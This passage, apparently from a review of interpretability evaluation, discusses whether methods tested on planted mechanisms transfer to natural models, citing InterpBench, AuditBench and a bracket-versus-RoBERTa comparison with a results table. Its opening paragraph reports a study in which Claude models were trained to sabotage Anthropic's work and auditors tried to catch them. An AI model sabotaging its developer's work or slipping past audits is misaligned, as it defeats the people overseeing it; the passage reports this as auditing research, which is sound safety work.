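Another game suggests that auditors can get far without interpretability tools when the model doesn't hide its flaw. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who read transcripts from an automated testing agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of other transcripts.

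### Planted and natural mechanisms

The main doubt about all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be simpler than a natural one, or that the model may store it differently. AuditBench gives some support for this, since tools that use activations helped with behaviours learned from documents but not with the same behaviours learned from conversations. Results may differ again for behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

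InterpBench shows a similar problem, because basic attribution patching did poorly there but had been almost as good as the version with integrated gradients on GPT-2's indirect object task. Gupta and colleagues suggest that one reason is the very small gradients they found in their models, possibly a result of training them to perfection. The integrated version did well on both, so part of the ranking carries over.

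Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared an artificial task with a natural one directly. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "([])", until they made no errors. To do this, a network has to match each bracket with its partner, so a method that scores pairs of symbols should rank these pairs highest. Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word's strongest interaction was with the word it depends on grammatically. A score of 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5:

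| Method and replacement for removed symbols | Brackets | English |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both, zero vectors | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Remove both, sampled text | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interactions, zero vectors | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interactions, sampled text | 0.923 | 0.696 |

Sampled text worked much better than zero vectors on brackets, but worse on English. Either the bracket results don't transfer to natural language, or RoBERTa relies less on this kind of grammar than is assumed in the scoring. Jumelet and Zuidema can't tell which, because nobody knows the right answer for RoBERTa.

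Yang and Kim respond to such doubts by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Gupta and colleagues make the same case for InterpBench, and *AttributionLab* (2023) describes its fully synthetic image tasks as a controlled laboratory for checking methods before deployment. The argument from easy tests works only if the planted task is easier in every way that matters to the method. Very small gradients, for example, make a task harder for gradient-based methods, however simple the circuit is. A failure is therefore most informative when its cause would also be present in ordinary models, as with guided backpropagation's tendency to highlight edges.

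A success is more limited evidence because it shows only that a method can find one kind of mechanism in one kind of model. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer trains a model that has to use a known cue and checks whether the planned method finds that cue. The result is more likely to apply to the real model if the developer uses the same architecture and similar data. The reversals between BERT and the recurrent network suggest repeating the dry run whenever the model or the task changes.
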